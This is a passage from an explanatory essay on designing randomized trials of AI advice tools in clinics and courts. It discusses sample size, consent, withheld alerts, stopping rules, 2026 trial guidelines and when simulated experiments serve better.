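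Researchers could instead study patients at higher risk. If treatment would normally fail in 10% of them, detecting the same relative reduction, from 10% to 9%, takes about 14,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. But the result might not apply to healthier patients.

Studying more common outcomes requires even fewer patients. Detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%, as in the Penda rollout, takes about 620 reviewed visits per group before the same allowance. This is one reason researchers often measure errors in notes instead of harm to patients. They may therefore have to choose between a more meaningful outcome that their trial is too small to study and a proxy they can measure precisely.

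Randomizing case by case would reduce the noise from differences between clinicians, but, as Raji and Liu argue, advice in one case may affect decisions in the next. Pooling several smaller trials avoids this problem if they measure the same outcome in the same way.

### Withholding advice, consent and stopping early

In a randomized trial, some people don't receive advice that might have helped them. During the Penda rollout, the software recorded red alerts that some patients' clinicians never saw, and some of those alerts may have been serious. The usual defense of withholding advice is that nobody yet knows whether it does more good than harm, and that patients without it receive ordinary care. This defense is reasonable for a new tool but weakens as evidence of a benefit accumulates.

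Researchers can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance on a few warnings that the software will always show, such as one about a possibly fatal drug dose. The trial would then measure the value of only the remaining alerts. A clinic that can't install the tool everywhere at once can also choose at random who gets it first, since this doesn't reduce the number of people who have it at any given time.

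Consent is difficult because one person receives the advice and someone else bears the consequences. Agweyu and colleagues sought consent from both clinical officers and patients. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) refused, and the trial excluded another 570 because their clinical officers had not consented. The patient refusals were probably too few to have changed the result much.

Valid consent is much harder to get in court or child protection cases. A parent under suspicion may agree because she fears that refusing will count against her, and the child can't consent. If only cooperative families took part, the trial would leave out many of the cases that matter most. An ethics committee can waive individual consent if the risk is low and the research would otherwise be impossible, but the county should still tell the public about the trial.

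Telling a defendant which group he is in could also bias the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the score affects his behavior only through the judge's decision, but someone who learns that an algorithm rated him dangerous might behave differently. A court could tell him about the experiment without revealing whether the judge saw his score.

Researchers should decide before a trial begins what evidence would make them stop it. If they check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Stopping rules reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at early checks.

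Rare harms are hard to detect in time to stop a trial. In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the group with alerts died or went to the hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. With so few events, only a very large difference could have justified stopping, so it was important that independent reviewers also examined each case. They found no case that the alerts had caused.

Selective outcomes can also bias a stopping rule. A safety board that monitors only new arrests would notice if a risk score led judges to release dangerous people, but not if it led them to detain harmless ones. The board should therefore also compare how many people were released and not arrested again in the group whose judges saw the score and the group whose judges did not. A lower number in the first group means that the score is increasing needless detentions.

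### The 2026 trial guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomize people's access to AI. It groups the possible problems under five principles:

- Construct validity: does the outcome measure what researchers care about?
- Internal validity: did access to the AI cause the difference?
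- External validity: to which people, tasks and systems does the result apply?
- Statistical conclusion validity: how large is the effect, and how certain is it?
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: can others check the work and repeat it?

A study's strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a large, well-randomized trial with a bad proxy can precisely estimate the effect on that proxy without showing the effect on the outcome of interest.

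Many of the guidelines address problems described above. Researchers should keep the model version constant, record which participants actually use the AI, and randomize whole groups when colleagues are likely to share access. They should choose one main outcome in advance and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models. They should also look for harms such as lost skills, which may appear only after long use or after the tool is removed.

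The paper also gives a template for stating results. For the Penda trial, the result would read something like this: among patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, giving clinical officers GPT-4o alerts multiplied the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by an estimated 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), compared with the same record system without alerts, over 12 weeks. Unlike "AI doesn't help patients", this wording shows how much would have to stay the same for the result to apply elsewhere.

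The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. In the Penda trial, for example, officers with alerts identified slightly fewer patients as being at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%, p = 0.023), which could be a real harm. But the trial made nine comparisons of this kind, and nine independent tests of a tool with no effect would have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Under the stricter threshold, the diabetes result is not significant, though it is worth investigating further.

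The stricter threshold also requires about 70% more participants, so the earlier example would need roughly 240,000 patients per group instead of 142,000. For rare outcomes, researchers may do better to run a smaller trial, report its estimate and uncertainty, and plan from the start to combine its results with those of other trials.

The advice on sample size suits laboratory studies better than field trials. When researchers have no earlier results, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which they call conservative. A fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% is about 0.015 standard deviations. A trial sized for the suggested effect would have almost no chance of detecting that difference.

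Testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as new and experienced staff, takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. The same is true of comparing the first half of a trial with the second, so a trial just large enough to show that advice works will usually be too small to show whether its effect is changing.

Some of the guidelines also conflict in practice. For example, screen recordings would show whether clinicians used the tool, but might change how they behave. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The guidelines cover only randomized trials, so they offer little help with studies like the one in Virginia.

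### When a simulated experiment is the better choice

A simulated experiment can be more valid than a field trial when the decision doesn't affect the outcome and the experiment uses the same people and materials as the job. Analysts who estimate forest cover from satellite images could do so in a test session with little loss of realism, and the researchers could choose images whose forest cover they already knew.

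Simulation is also better for studying rare and dangerous advice. The physicians in the Penda trial rated only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, too few to show which kinds of bad advice clinicians accept. No trial could ethically create more bad alerts for real patients. In a simulation, researchers could show 20 unsafe alerts about fictional patients to each of 100 clinicians, collect 2,000 responses and then explain the errors.

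Researchers could use a similar session to separate aversion from reasonable doubt about a proxy. They could show child-protection screeners the same scores, equally accurate in both cases, but tell half that the scores predict removal from home and half that they predict serious injury. If the group told about injury relied on the scores more, at least some of the resistance would be about what the algorithm predicts. If both groups ignored the scores equally, the choice of outcome would be a less likely explanation.

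These sessions should use professionals, realistic records and a normal workload. Even then, clinicians might accept an unsafe alert more or less often than they would with a patient in the room. Comparisons between alerts are likely to be more reliable than the acceptance rate for any one alert, so a clinic could use them to choose which design to test in a field trial.
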